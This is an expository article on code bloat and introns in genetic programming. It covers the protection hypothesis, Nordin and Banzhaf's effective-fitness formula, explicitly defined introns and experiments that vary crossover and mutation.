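# Code bloat and protective introns in genetic programming

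## Evolved programs and the code in them that does nothing

Genetic programming produces computer programs by breeding them. It starts from a population of random programs, runs each on a task, scores the results and builds new programs from parts of the better ones. The cycle repeats until some program does the task well enough or time runs out. The resulting programs tend to be longer than the task requires. They usually contain code that could be deleted without changing any of their answers, and over a long run this code accumulates while the scores barely change. Researchers call this growth *bloat* and the code itself *introns*, after the stretches of a gene that a cell discards before it builds a protein.

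Researchers have long disagreed about why idle code accumulates. According to the protection hypothesis, introns shield the working parts of a program. Breeding alters programs at random places, and changes to idle code do no damage, so programs with a lot of it leave more undamaged offspring. Rival theories attribute the growth to the mechanics of breeding or to the large number of long programs that the search can find. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) reviewed the competing theories in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* and found none that the field as a whole accepted.

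### How programs breed

Most genetic programming systems store a program as a tree. The inner nodes are functions, such as `+` or `max`, and the leaves are variables and constants. In the program `max(x + x, x + 3 * y)`, `max` is the root, the two additions are directly below it, and the multiplication is below the second addition. A node and everything below it form a branch, or subtree.

A run begins with a few hundred or a few thousand small random trees, commonly between two and six levels deep. The system runs every tree on a set of test inputs and measures its fitness, which is how close its outputs come to the target outputs. In the sample problem that Poli and colleagues work through, the target output is x² + x + 1 for values of x between −1 and 1.

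Fitness then determines which programs reproduce. In the most common scheme, tournament selection, the system draws a handful of programs at random and makes the fittest a parent. Only the ranking matters, so a program that is slightly better than its rivals wins as surely as one that is much better. Small advantages can therefore have a large effect on which programs reproduce. Because the draw is random, middling programs also have some chance of producing offspring.

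New programs come from variation operators, the procedures that alter candidates during the search. The main one is subtree crossover. It picks a random node in a copy of one parent, cuts away the branch at that node, and puts in its place a copy of a randomly chosen branch from the other parent. Take the parents

- `(x + y) + 3`, which has five nodes, and
- `(y + 1) * (x / 2)`, which has seven.

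Suppose the system randomly picks the branch `x + y` in the first parent and `x / 2` in the second. The offspring is `(x / 2) + 3`. The system throws away the branch `x + y`, and both parents remain intact for further matings.

Mutation needs only one parent. Subtree mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new one, while point mutation visits each node in the tree and, with a small probability, swaps its function or leaf for another of the same kind. Traditionally, crossover produces at least 90 percent of the offspring and mutation about 1 percent, and any others are unchanged copies.

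Because crossover can put any branch in any position, functions have to accept whatever input they receive. Designers usually make every function take and return the same type of value, and they modify operations that could fail. Division by zero, for instance, typically returns 1. Poli and colleagues point out that this is convenient because evolution can easily make the constant 0 with `x - x` and the constant 1 by dividing x by itself. It also makes idle code easy to build, since a program that can produce zero can multiply it by any other code, which then has no effect on the result.

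A change to a program is destructive, neutral or constructive depending on whether the offspring is less fit than its parent, equally fit or fitter. Destructive changes are the most common. In *Controlling Bloat*, a dissertation that surveys theories of code growth, Silva (2008) describes standard crossover as usually very destructive and notes that it rarely produces offspring better than their parents, especially late in a run. At that stage, the best outcome a program is likely to have is offspring as fit as itself.

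### Active code and two kinds of intron

Active code is code whose removal would change the program's output on the inputs used to score it. An intron is code that one could remove without changing that output. In `(x / 2) + 3` all five nodes are active. Suppose, though, that later matings attach another branch and the program becomes

`((x / 2) + 3) + 0 * (y + 1)`

It now has eleven nodes and computes exactly what it computed before.

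The added branch, `0 * (y + 1)`, contains two kinds of code that does nothing. *Inviable* code cannot affect the output no matter what replaces it. The X in `if(false) X` is inviable because it never runs, and the X in `0 * X`, like the `y + 1` here, is inviable because its value is always multiplied by zero. *Inoperative* code has no effect now but could have one if changed. For example, `X - X` contributes nothing, but changing the value of either X would make the result nonzero. Silva calls inoperative code unoptimized code, and other writers use the terms syntactic and semantic introns for roughly the same division. The zero and the multiplication sign in the added branch are also inoperative, because the whole branch could be removed without loss, but changing the 0 to a 2 would let `y + 1` affect the output.

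The table works through some changes to the eleven-node program, and one change to a variant that ends in `y - y` instead.

| Change | Program afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `y` in the last branch becomes `x / 2` | `((x / 2) + 3) + 0 * ((x / 2) + 1)` | unchanged |
| `y + 1` becomes any other branch B | `((x / 2) + 3) + 0 * B` | unchanged |
| `0` becomes `2` | `((x / 2) + 3) + 2 * (y + 1)` | off by `2 * (y + 1)` |
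| `2` in the first branch becomes `y` | `((x / y) + 3) + 0 * (y + 1)` | different |
| In the variant, the second `y` becomes `1` | `((x / 2) + 3) + (y - 1)` | off by `y - 1` |

Counting nodes gives the arithmetic behind the protection hypothesis. In the eleven-node program, three crossover points (the `+`, the `y` and the `1` below the zero) are safe whatever subtree crossover inserts, so a uniformly random choice is safe 27 percent of the time. Many systems follow John Koza's suggestion and choose inner nodes 90 percent of the time, to stop crossover from mostly swapping single leaves. This lowers the chance of picking a safe point to about 21 percent. If the inviable branch grows to n nodes and the eight nodes outside it stay the same, the chance under uniform choice is n/(n + 8), which is half when n is 8 and nine tenths when n is 72. Crossover within the active code is as likely to do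 damage as before, but it happens less often as the inviable branch grows.

The variant ending in `y - y` has nine nodes, none of which is safe against every replacement. A change there can still be harmless by chance, as when a leaf replaces an identical leaf, but so can a change to active code. A count of "introns" that combines the two kinds is therefore a poor guide to how well a program can withstand crossover. The dilution also depends on crossover making one cut per offspring, however long the program is. Point mutation is applied to each node separately, so extra idle nodes don't protect the active ones.

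The definitions need two qualifications. First, whether code is an intron depends on the inputs used for scoring. Poli and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that returns one value if x is greater than 15.43 and another if it is not. If that program is scored only on values of x between −1 and 1, the code for the first case is an intron, even though it would determine the output at x = 20. Second, some functions do more than return a number. In a program that steers a robot, X might be an instruction to drive forward, and multiplying its value by zero does not undo the movement.

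### First reports and first explanations

Koza published the first book on genetic programming in 1992, and Silva recounts that most of the evolved programs in it contained code that could be removed without changing the results. To deal with this, Koza capped the depth of the trees that crossover could create, usually at 17 levels, a limit that later work adopted. He also routinely simplified expressions and deleted redundant parts from the solutions at the end of a run.

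Over the following years researchers also noticed that the average program size would stay roughly level for a number of generations and then climb fast, usually with no matching gain in fitness. Some growth is expected, because a run starts from small random trees and a hard problem may need a larger program than any of them. Poli and colleagues therefore reserve the word bloat for growth without significant return in fitness. Bloat also slows runs. They estimate running time as the product of the number of runs, generations, programs, test inputs and nodes per program, so a population whose programs double in size takes about twice as long to score. Large programs are also hard to read and may do poorly on inputs outside the test set.

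Depth limits contain bloat but don't explain why it happens, and they have side effects. Many systems replace an oversized offspring with a copy of its parent in the next generation. Parents already close to the limit are the most likely to produce oversized offspring, so the system copies them most often, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit.

The idea that non-functional code, or introns, protects functional code seems to have begun in conversation between colleagues. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, trace it to Tackett's 1994 dissertation, *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs*, which credits it to Andrew Singleton, a programmer who wrote an early and fast genetic programming system. They say that introns draw genetic operations away from functional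 code simply by providing more places where those operations can occur. The larger the introns, the less likely crossover is to disrupt the functional code, so larger trees tend to have fitter children.

Tackett relayed the idea that introns protect programs from damage by crossover, but he did not accept it. He thought introns spread by hitchhiking, in which useless code gets copied along with very useful code that happens to sit next to it. As Silva reports the argument, he had tried brood recombination, a gentler form of crossover, and found that programs grew no less under it. If growth were a defence against damage, less damage should have meant less growth. This counts against protection, though not decisively, since gentler crossover still does some harm and idle code could still be useful as a defence.

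Peter Angeline took up the idea in a chapter of the same year, where he called the idle code introns. In a later note he says he believes he was the first to make the connection. He also took an unusually favourable view of the code. He thought it emerged by itself and protected the developing program from crossover, while colleagues saw it as waste and spoke of bloating. He warned against suppressing something that, in words Silva quotes, "may be crucial to the successful development of genetic programs". He argued partly that artificial introns, which are deliberately inserted, had helped in genetic algorithms, the older technique that breeds strings of symbols. Later trials in genetic programming only partly support him. Silva finds that artificial introns have generally helped where programs are linear lists of instructions, but have usually made the search worse where programs are trees.

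The phrase "defense against crossover" comes from Lee Altenberg, a theorist of evolution. In *Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming*, Altenberg (1994) drew up a rough table of which properties of an evolving system its designer specifies and which emerge during the run. He listed only adaptation as emergent in a classical genetic algorithm, but marked the genetics and the representation as partly emergent in genetic programming too. The protection hypothesis requires this partial emergence, because although a designer fixes the crossover procedure, the damage it does depends on the structure of the programs it cuts, which can evolve.

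Protective introns spread through their effect on offspring. Evolution doesn't look ahead, so saying that introns arise "in order to" protect can be misleading. Take the five-node program `(x / 2) + 3` and its eleven-node equivalent. They have the same fitness, so selection picks them as parents equally often. Crossover then breaks the short program's offspring more often, because some cuts in the long one fall inside the branch multiplied by zero. The next round of selection favors the intact offspring, and a disproportionate number of them descend from the long program and carry its idle branch. The extra code therefore spreads without raising the fitness of any program that has it.

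### Why growth must come through selection

Crossover does not make programs longer on average, so it does not explain their growth that simply. Suppose one parent has a nodes and the other b, and crossover chooses a branch of s nodes in the first and a branch of r nodes in the second. If the first parent receives the second's branch in place of its own, the offspring has a − s + r nodes. If the second parent is the receiver instead, with the same two branches, the offspring has b − r + s. The two sizes add up to a + b, whatever s and r are. In ordinary subtree crossover either parent is equally likely to be the receiver, so the expected size of an offspring is the average size of its parents.

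The two offspring can still differ greatly in size. With the parents from the earlier example, crossover might replace the leaf `y` in `(x + y) + 3` with the entire second parent, which makes a program of eleven nodes. The other offspring is then the single node `y`. Together the offspring have twelve nodes, the same total as their parents, which have five and seven.

Since crossover leaves the expected mean alone, the mean size of the next generation can depend only on which programs become parents. Poli and colleagues give this as an equation:

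E[μ(t + 1)] = Σ ℓ · p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t + 1) is the mean program size in generation t + 1, E stands for the expected value, ℓ runs over all program sizes, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection in generation t draws a program of size ℓ. Writing Φ(ℓ, t) for the proportion of programs in generation t that have size ℓ, one gets the expected change:

E[μ(t + 1) − μ(t)] = Σ ℓ · (p(ℓ, t) − Φ(ℓ, t))

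If half the programs in a population have five nodes and half have eleven, the mean size is 8 nodes. If selection draws both sizes equally often, the expected mean of the next generation is also 8. If it draws the short ones with probability 0.4 and the long ones with probability 0.6, the expected mean is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 11 = 8.6. Bloat requires selection to draw some of the smaller sizes less often than their share of the population, and some of the larger sizes more often.

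The result is exact, but only for selection combined with symmetric subtree crossover, in which the choice of crossover points does not depend on the order of the parents. Subtree mutation can shift the mean by itself if the new branches are larger or smaller than the old ones, and a depth limit also interferes with the result. The equation gives an expected value, and a small population may deviate from it.

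Experiments support this too. According to Silva, Tackett found that growth rose in direct proportion to the strength of selection and vanished only when the system ignored fitness altogether. Later studies with random selection also found no bloat. Tackett used his finding to argue against Altenberg's suggestion that programs grow because crossover can add any amount of code but cannot shrink a program below the smallest possible size. The size equation gives a second reason to reject that suggestion for symmetric subtree crossover. *Bloat is Unnatural* (Stringer and Wu, 2004) reports that in genetic algorithms with variable-length strings, the average individual got shorter when there was no selection, or when selection was for a property unrelated to length. The equation does not cover these strings, because they are not trees, but the result is further evidence that variable-length evolution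 does not produce growth by default.

Any explanation of bloat has to be consistent with the equation, which does not itself explain why programs grow. It does narrow the question to why selection would favour larger programs when the extra code does not improve their scores.

Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf explain the growth with a quantitative form of the protection hypothesis. They define a program's *effective fitness* as its fitness minus the expected loss of offspring to destructive crossover, and inviable code reduces that loss. Terence Soule tested protection on three problems and judged it a definite cause but too weak to explain all the growth. He added *removal bias*, in which crossovers that remove a small branch do less harm than those that remove a large one, while the size of the incoming branch matters little, so the surviving offspring have on average gained more code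 than they lost. A third explanation is *modification depth*: changes far from the root tend to do less damage, and large trees have more places far from the root. According to the theory of *search-space drift*, there are more long programs than short ones at any given level of fitness, so a search that moves among equally good programs will mostly find long ones. The last explanation, *crossover bias*, involves lopsided exchanges like the one that left a single `y`. Crossover keeps producing tiny programs that cannot solve the problem, and selection discards them, which raises the average size of the parents.

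## Nordin and Banzhaf's account of protection from crossover

In *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), Nordin and Banzhaf turned the protection hypothesis into a formula. The formula predicts bloat, but it also predicts that active code should tend to get shorter. Most of the paper is about this shortening, which they called compression.

### What crossover did to their programs

Nordin and Banzhaf's programs were lists of instructions rather than trees. They ran on a register machine, a simple computer that keeps numbers in a small set of slots called registers. Each instruction adds, subtracts or multiplies two numbers and writes the result to a register. One number must come from a register, but the other can be a small constant. Each instruction takes up 32 bits, and crossover can cut only between instructions. It picks two points in each parent and swaps the instructions between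 them. Mutation flips single bits.

The task was to reproduce a polynomial with large constants from ten input-output pairs. The population had 2,000 programs. Selection was fitness-proportional, so a program twice as fit as another got twice as many copies on average.

To see what crossover does, Nordin and Banzhaf compared a program's error before and after it:

change = 100 × (error before − error after) / error before

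A program whose error rises from 10 to 15 scores −50, and one whose error falls from 10 to 5 scores +50. Nordin and Banzhaf grouped all scores of −100 or worse into a single bar of their chart. In an early generation that bar was the tallest, so the most common result of crossover was an error at least twice as large as before. The next most common result was no change, and these two outcomes dominated throughout the run.

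They counted introns by replacing the instructions of a program, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. If the program still gave the same output on all ten inputs, they counted the original instruction as an intron. Suppose a program contains `r1 = r2 * 3`, and a later instruction overwrites `r1` before any instruction reads it. Replacing the multiplication then doesn't change the output. The active length is the total length minus the number of introns.

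The count misses introns that are idle only as a group. For example, `a = a + 1` and `a = a - 1` have no joint effect, but blanking out either one alone changes the output. Nordin and Banzhaf report that such groups were a small proportion of the code in the first generations and that single idle instructions soon replaced them. Every missed intron is counted as active code, which makes their figure for active length too high, although they call it a lower bound. The test can also make active length look too low, so the figure is best read as an estimate. If a program contains `r1 = r2 + 3` twice in a row, blanking out either copy leaves the output unchanged, so the test marks both as introns although the program needs one of them.

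### Deriving effective fitness

For the derivation, fitness is a score for which higher is better. Take a program with fitness f that makes up a proportion P of the population, and let f̄ be the average fitness. With selection alone, its expected proportion in the next generation is P · f / f̄. Crossover then damages some of the copies, and the fraction that it damages is the product of three quantities:

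- p_c, the probability that a copy undergoes crossover at all;
- C_e / C_a, the active length divided by the total length, which is the probability that crossover hits active code;
- p_d, the probability that a hit on active code makes the program less fit.

The copies that remain intact are the rest, so the expected proportion in the next generation is about

P · (f / f̄) · (1 − p_c · (C_e / C_a) · p_d)

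Nordin and Banzhaf noticed that one can move the factor in brackets over to the fitness. Selection followed by crossover then has the same effect as selection alone, provided that selection acts on effective fitness instead of f:

f_e = f · (1 − p_c · (C_e / C_a) · p_d)

The paper also uses the term "probability of destructive crossover" for whole programs, where it means the proportion of all crossovers that do harm. This proportion is roughly C_e / C_a times the p_d in the formula, because it already takes into account the crossovers that hit introns and do no harm. Substituting it for p_d would therefore count the introns twice.

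With p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8, crossover damages 72 percent of the copies of a program without introns. The table compares three programs under these values.

| Program | f | Active length | Total length | Copies damaged | f_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without introns | 10 | 20 | 20 | 72% | 2.8 |
| A, with 180 introns | 10 | 20 | 200 | 7.2% | 9.28 |
| B, with 15 introns | 8 | 5 | 20 | 18% | 6.56 |

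The introns more than triple A's effective fitness without changing what A computes. B is worse at the task than A, yet it leaves more than twice as many intact copies as the version of A without introns. A needs 22 introns to overtake B.

Each further intron helps less. The first 20 introns raise A's effective fitness from 2.8 to 6.4, while 20 more at a total length of 200 raise it only from 9.28 to about 9.35. The benefit never falls to zero, so the formula puts no upper limit on growth. Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues used this in their textbook *Genetic Programming* (1998) to explain why programs start growing rapidly late in a run. Early on, a program's descendants can gain a lot by solving the task better. Once improvements become hard to find, adding introns is the easiest remaining way to raise effective fitness. According to the textbook, introns make up 40 to 60 percent of all code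 in the early and middle parts of a run and nearly all of it later.

The formula matches the speed of that late growth less well. The gain from doubling a program's length halves with every doubling. For A, it is 0.36 at a length of 200, 0.18 at 400 and 0.09 at 800. The percentage growth rate should therefore fall as programs get longer, but Nordin and Banzhaf report that total length kept growing exponentially in longer runs. Either something else contributed to the growth or the values held constant in the formula actually varied.

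### The pressure on active code

Shortening a program's active code while f stays the same also raises its effective fitness, but only if the program already has introns. When A has none, cutting its active length from 20 to 10 leaves all of its code active, and f_e stays at 2.8. With 20 introns, the same cut raises f_e from 6.4 to 7.6. With 980 introns, it raises f_e only from 9.86 to 9.93, because crossover already hardly ever hits active code. For a given active length, the gain from shortening is greatest when introns and active code are about equally long. Banzhaf and colleagues accordingly list some introns among the conditions for compression, along with a high probability of destructive crossover and a system in which active code is easier to shorten than introns are to add.

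The experiment showed roughly this sequence. From generation 2 to generation 7, the average error fell fast and the lengths changed little. As the improvement slowed, the average active length fell. Total length then began to grow exponentially, while active length stayed small and the average error continued to fall. The programs were short throughout the 40 generations that Nordin and Banzhaf plotted, with an average total length below 700 bits (fewer than 22 instructions).

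They also charted the effects of crossover generation by generation. The spike at "no change" grew, and after about generation 15 the spike of severe damage shrank as the gap between total and active length widened. This confirms that introns dilute the damage, but it doesn't show that they spread for that reason. Any process that filled the programs with idle instructions, including Tackett's hitchhiking, would have made more crossovers harmless. The fall in active length is better evidence that introns spread because they protect, since hitchhiking gives no obvious reason for it. Banzhaf and colleagues add a result from Soule and James Foster, who found significantly more active code in virtually every generation when they allowed no destructive crossover.

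Nordin and Banzhaf thought compression had both good and bad effects. Shorter active code is more likely to capture a general rule. For example, given the pairs 0→0, 1→1, 2→4 and 3→9, evolution could produce a program that lists the four answers or the program `x * x`, but only the shorter one is right for x = 5. But compression can also favour a short program that solves part of the problem over a longer one that solves all of it, as with B and the unpadded A. They considered this undesirable in most applications and blamed it for runs that settle too early on a poor solution.

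The account also implies that a limit on program size can prevent a correct solution from spreading. A long correct solution may need introns many times its own length before its effective fitness exceeds that of a short, incomplete solution, and the limit may leave no room for them. Nordin and Banzhaf found that a tight limit sometimes made runs converge faster, but the runs often failed to reach an optimal solution.

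A direct penalty on length works similarly. If P now stands for the penalty per unit of length, the formula becomes

f_e = f − P · C_a − f · p_c · (C_e / C_a) · p_d

For A, the loss to crossover is 144 / C_a. As total length grows, the penalty rises and this loss falls, so their sum is smallest when the length is the square root of 144 / P. That length is 120 when P = 0.01 and 60 when P = 0.04. A small penalty therefore stops the growth but leaves some introns in place. In the paper's experiment, a moderate constant penalty eventually removed all the introns, and the run failed to find an optimal solution. Nordin and Banzhaf suggested a penalty that varies over the run and increases towards the end.

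Nordin and Banzhaf applied the same reasoning to subroutines. When a program uses the same block of code several times, moving the block into a subroutine replaces the copies with short calls and reduces the active length. Removing the copies has to save more code than defining and calling the subroutine adds, which would explain why subroutines do not spread on simple problems. Nordin and Banzhaf had only initial experiments to support this.

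### What the formula assumes

The ratio C_e / C_a is the chance that crossover hits active code if it makes a single cut and damages only the code at that cut. The register-machine crossover swaps everything between two points, so it can remove active instructions even when both points lie among introns. Protection therefore depends on the arrangement of the introns as well as their number. Suppose a program has 180 introns and 20 active instructions, and crossover picks its two points at random. The ratio implies a 90 percent chance that the swapped stretch misses the active instructions, however they are arranged. The actual chance is about 81 percent if they are all at one end, about 40 percent if they form a block in the middle, and about 4 percent if they are spread out evenly.

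Banzhaf and colleagues also predicted that most growth would be at the ends of programs, or at the tips of the branches in trees, because introns with active code on both sides should protect poorly. They cite Soule's observation that trees do grow mainly at their tips.

The derivation also treats all introns as inviable, but most introns in the experiment cannot have been, because the machine had no conditional instructions. If crossover replaces the idle `r1 = r2 * 3` with an instruction that writes to `r2`, the output may well change. Nordin and Banzhaf acknowledged that such introns are not fully immune. They argued that swapping one idle stretch for another does no harm, so introns protect as long as other programs in the population have them too. The formula leaves out this dependence on the rest of the population.

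As a further simplification, the formula uses the same p_d for every hit, whether crossover removes one instruction or half the program. Soule's removal bias is based on the observation that p_d varies with the amount removed. The formula also treats a slightly damaged copy as a total loss and ignores crossovers that improve a program. Treating damage as all or nothing is reasonable for this problem because the distribution has two tall spikes, but other problems may have more outcomes in between.

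Fitness-proportional selection is the easiest assumption to relax. Under tournament selection, where only rank matters, the expected number of copies that the program receives replaces f, and the factor for surviving crossover is unchanged. Nordin and Banzhaf report that other selection methods changed the strength of the effects but not the general results.

Banzhaf and colleagues later extended the formula to other variation operators. Each operator has its own probability of use, probability of doing harm and measure of active length, because code that is safe from one operator may not be safe from another. They observed this in programs that evolved under different settings. With a lot of crossover, typical introns looked like `r1 = r1 + 0`, which a mutation easily turns into active code. When they increased mutation, they found large numbers of introns like `r1 = r2 >> r3`. Here `>>`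 shifts the bits of a number to the right, which amounts to dividing it by a power of two, so changes to the inputs often leave the result unchanged. The kind of intron that accumulates thus appears to depend on how programs are changed, as one would expect from the protection hypothesis. The extended formula still assumes that longer programs do not receive more changes, which is false when mutation is applied to each instruction separately.

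### Two similar accounts

Blickle and Thiele (1994), in *Genetic Programming and Redundancy*, had reached almost the same result for trees a year earlier. They called a branch redundant if the program's output does not depend on what the branch contains. This is inviable code, and their theory is free of the difficulty with the register-machine introns. If p_r is the redundant proportion of a tree, the probability that the tree survives crossover with its behaviour intact is at least

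1 − p_c + p_c · p_r

Since 1 − p_r is the active proportion, this equals Nordin and Banzhaf's survival factor with p_d set to 1. In effect, Blickle and Thiele assumed that crossover in active code always does harm, and treated the exceptions as too rare to matter.

They then followed equally fit trees over several generations. Selection gives such trees the same number of copies, so their numbers differ only because some survive crossover more often. With p_c = 0.9, a tree that is 50 percent redundant survives with probability 0.55, and one that is 60 percent redundant survives with probability 0.64. If both start out equally common and their redundancy stays the same, after ten generations there are about 22 copies of the less redundant tree for every 100 of the other. Redundancy therefore rises among equally fit programs. Each level of fitness requires a minimum amount of active code, so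 redundancy can keep rising only if the programs grow.

They tested this on the 6-multiplexer, a standard problem in which a program must use two inputs to choose which of four others to return. Populations had 200 trees of at most 50 nodes, and most results are averages over 100 runs. To find redundant branches, they inserted a NOT above each branch in turn and checked whether the program's output changed for any input. A Boolean branch can only return true or false, so flipping its value covers every change a replacement could make. The test therefore finds inviable code exactly, unlike Nordin and Banzhaf's. In a run that had stalled between generations 4 and 15, redundancy rose at every level of fitness.

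Blickle and Thiele found less redundancy under stronger selection. At generation 50, it was only about half as high in tournaments of ten programs as in tournaments of two. They attributed this to the number of copies each tree receives. With p_c = 0.9, crossover leaves a tree without redundancy intact about one time in ten, so the tree needs about ten copies per generation to persist. When the best trees are still rare, a tournament of size ten gives each of them about that many. A tournament of size two gives each only about two, so a tree must be at least 44 percent redundant to persist. On this account, protection matters most when selection produces few copies of the best programs. These results appear to conflict with Tackett's finding that growth increases with selection, but Tackett compared tree sizes at the same generation. Blickle and Thiele compared them at the same average fitness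 and found that stronger selection gave smaller trees.

In *Accurate Replication in Genetic Programming*, McPhee and Miller (1995) asked how likely a program is to have children that compute the same thing as it does. They showed for specific cases that, among fit programs, larger trees are more likely to produce such children through crossover, and that this raises the average size of fit programs. Some of their experiments agreed with the analysis, but in others the expected growth did not appear, so they concluded that the phenomenon is common but not universal. They also thought that large inert branches make a solution harder to find but help it spread once the population has one. They advised against using sets of functions from which evolution can easily build irrelevant code.

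Three pairs of researchers, starting from slightly different assumptions, each derived a reproductive advantage for padded programs. Their agreement supports the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence of how much the advantage contributes to growth in real runs. McPhee and Miller's negative cases show that a system can lack the advantage or have too little of it to matter.

### Letting programs choose where crossover cuts

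If introns spread because they draw crossover away from active code, a designer could protect that code without the idle instructions. Nordin and Banzhaf had already mentioned allowing crossover only at certain points and letting those points evolve. Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf (1996) put a version of this idea into practice in *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming*.

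An explicitly defined intron is a number attached to a possible crossover point. It evolves along with the program and changes the probability that crossover cuts at that point, but it doesn't affect what the program computes. Suppose a program has ten crossover points, each with the value 1, and crossover chooses among them in proportion to their values. Each point receives 10 percent of the cuts. If the value at one point rises to 11, that point receives 55 percent and each of the others 5 percent. Ten extra idle instructions at the same place would change the probabilities for a single cut in the same way, but the computer would have to store and run them.

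Banzhaf and colleagues distinguished two kinds of protection. Global protection shields the program as a whole, as in the formula for effective fitness. Structural protection shields blocks within it. If cuts tend to fall in the gaps between useful blocks, crossover passes the blocks on whole, and other programs can use them. They regarded global protection as almost always harmful, because a population that exchanges nothing but introns has stopped improving, but thought structural protection could be very useful in the earlier stages of a run. As evidence that structural protection occurs, they mapped where introns lay in programs of up to 250 instructions over five million tournaments. Positions switched between idle and active at first but later settled, and in their experiments idle and active code tended to form groups. Structural protection would produce such groups, but the map doesn't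 show that crossover was exchanging useful blocks.

Nordin and colleagues report that explicitly defined introns can improve fitness, performance on new inputs and computing time. These introns partly replaced ordinary ones, and in some situations the two together gave better results than ordinary introns alone. The partial replacement is the most informative finding for the protection hypothesis. If ordinary introns spread because they redirect crossover, selection for them should weaken once something else redirects it. There is no reason to expect this if they spread because long programs are abundant.

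However, Banzhaf and colleagues later recalled that evolution quickly got stuck on mediocre solutions when the values could rise too easily. They also cite Andre and Teller, who got very bad results when they added nodes that only took up space. Angeline, by contrast, got excellent results with a tree-based system in which the values could change only by small random steps from their previous levels. Banzhaf and colleagues tentatively suggest that the results differ because protection was easier to add in some systems than in others. A population can raise its effective fitness by solving the task better or by adding protection, and if protection is very easy to add, the population adds it early and stops getting better at the task. This explanation fits all three results, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the studies also differed in other ways. Angeline's success is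 also an exception to Silva's finding that artificial introns usually make results worse in trees.

### Keeping instructions whole

A designer can also rule out some kinds of damage from the start. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025), in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, tried this in Cartesian genetic programming, where a program is a fixed-length list of nodes. Each node holds a function and the positions of the values it uses, which can come from the program's inputs or any earlier nodes. Nodes that do not feed into the output are idle. Earlier studies had mostly found that crossover makes the search worse, and the usual practice is to do without it. A single parent produces a few mutated offspring, and the best of them replaces the parent if it is at least as good.

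The usual encoding writes the nodes as a flat string of numbers. With two inputs per node, every node takes up three numbers, and two out of three possible cuts fall inside a node. Such a cut gives the offspring a node that combines a function from one parent with an input from the other. In uniform crossover, which picks each number from either parent at random, all three numbers come from the same parent only a quarter of the time. Under node preservation, crossover exchanges only complete nodes. A similar change to mutation replaces the whole node with a random new one, whereas standard point mutation alters the node's function or inputs.

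They compared twelve combinations on ten problems in which the program has to reproduce a mathematical function. Each combination was run 50 times per problem, for 6,000 generations per run. They used the final results to estimate each combination's probability of producing the best program of the twelve. If all were equally good, each probability would be 0.083. The averages over the ten problems were as follows.

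| Crossover | With point mutation | With node mutation |
|---|---|---|
| None, single parent | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| One-point, flat string | 0.063 | 0.069 |
| One-point, whole nodes | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| Uniform, flat string | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| Uniform, whole nodes | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| Subgraph | 0.127 | 0.119 |

Subgraph crossover, which Roman Kalkreuth and colleagues introduced in 2017, preserves nodes by design. It also cuts only within the range of active nodes and reconnects the first active node after the cut, so that both parts of the offspring remain in use.

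Keeping nodes whole helped both one-point and uniform crossover, sometimes by a large margin. On the Koza-3 problem, with node mutation, it reduced the median error of uniform crossover from 0.024 to 0.005. There were exceptions, such as the Ackley function, where one-point crossover did slightly better with the flat string. Node mutation had a small advantage over point mutation, with a combined probability of 0.52 against 0.48.

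The poor result for search without crossover deserves less weight because those single-parent runs produced four offspring per generation, compared with 40 in the runs with crossover. Over the same number of generations, they tried about a tenth as many programs. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf note that the result contradicts most of the literature and leave it for future work. This problem does not affect the comparisons between whole nodes and flat strings, which both used 40 offspring.

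The study did not measure how often each kind of crossover was destructive, so its evidence that protection caused the improvement is indirect. If destructive crossover compresses active code, gentler crossover should leave more of it. Consistent with this, one-point crossover with whole nodes was less likely to produce the smallest program. Its average probability of doing so was 0.033 with point mutation, compared with 0.097 for the flat string. Another possible explanation is that a program needs more nodes to fit the target function better. The single-parent runs support this explanation, since they had no crossover to protect against but still tended to produce the smallest programs.

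## Tests that change how mutations are dealt out

Nordin and Banzhaf's effective fitness depends on crossover making as many cuts in a short program as in a long one. If idle code spreads because it absorbs cuts that would otherwise hit active code, making more cuts in longer programs should remove the benefit. Researchers can therefore test the protection hypothesis by altering how many changes each program receives and observing the effect on program size.

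### The arithmetic of dilution

Take a program with L nodes, k of them active, and suppose that the variation operator changes m nodes picked at random. Each change misses the active code with probability 1 − k/L, so the chance that all of them miss is about

(1 − k/L)^m

Now suppose that the operator goes through the program node by node and changes each one with probability q. The active code escapes if none of its k nodes changes, which has probability

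(1 − q)^k

This formula does not include the length L. The table compares the two rules for a program with 20 active nodes when m = 4 and q = 0.05.

| Total length | Chance of escape, four changes per program | Chance of escape, 5% per node | Average number of changes at 5% per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 20 |

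Under the per-node rule, the longest program receives twenty times as many changes as the shortest, but on average 19 of every 20 land on idle code. The active nodes receive one change on average, regardless of program length.

When every program receives the same fixed number of changes, being long helps more as that number rises. With one change per program, going from 40 to 400 nodes raises the chance of escape from 0.5 to 0.95, a factor of 1.9. With four changes, the factor is 13. Extra mutations harm short programs more than long ones, so if protection is one cause of growth, adding mutations should speed it up.

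Under the per-node rule, a program can lower its risk only by having less active code. Cutting the active code from 20 nodes to 10 raises the chance of escape from 0.36 to 0.60. This holds even for a program without introns, which gains nothing from such a cut in Nordin and Banzhaf's formula. Evolution therefore favours less active code under the per-node rule, but padding under Nordin and Banzhaf's.

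Both formulas assume that a change to idle code is harmless, so inoperative nodes belong in k, even though they are introns.

### Adding mutations that leave size alone

*An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule and Heckendorn, 2002) tested the prediction about extra mutations by adding single-node mutations, which leave a tree's size and shape unchanged. The programs grew faster with the added mutations.

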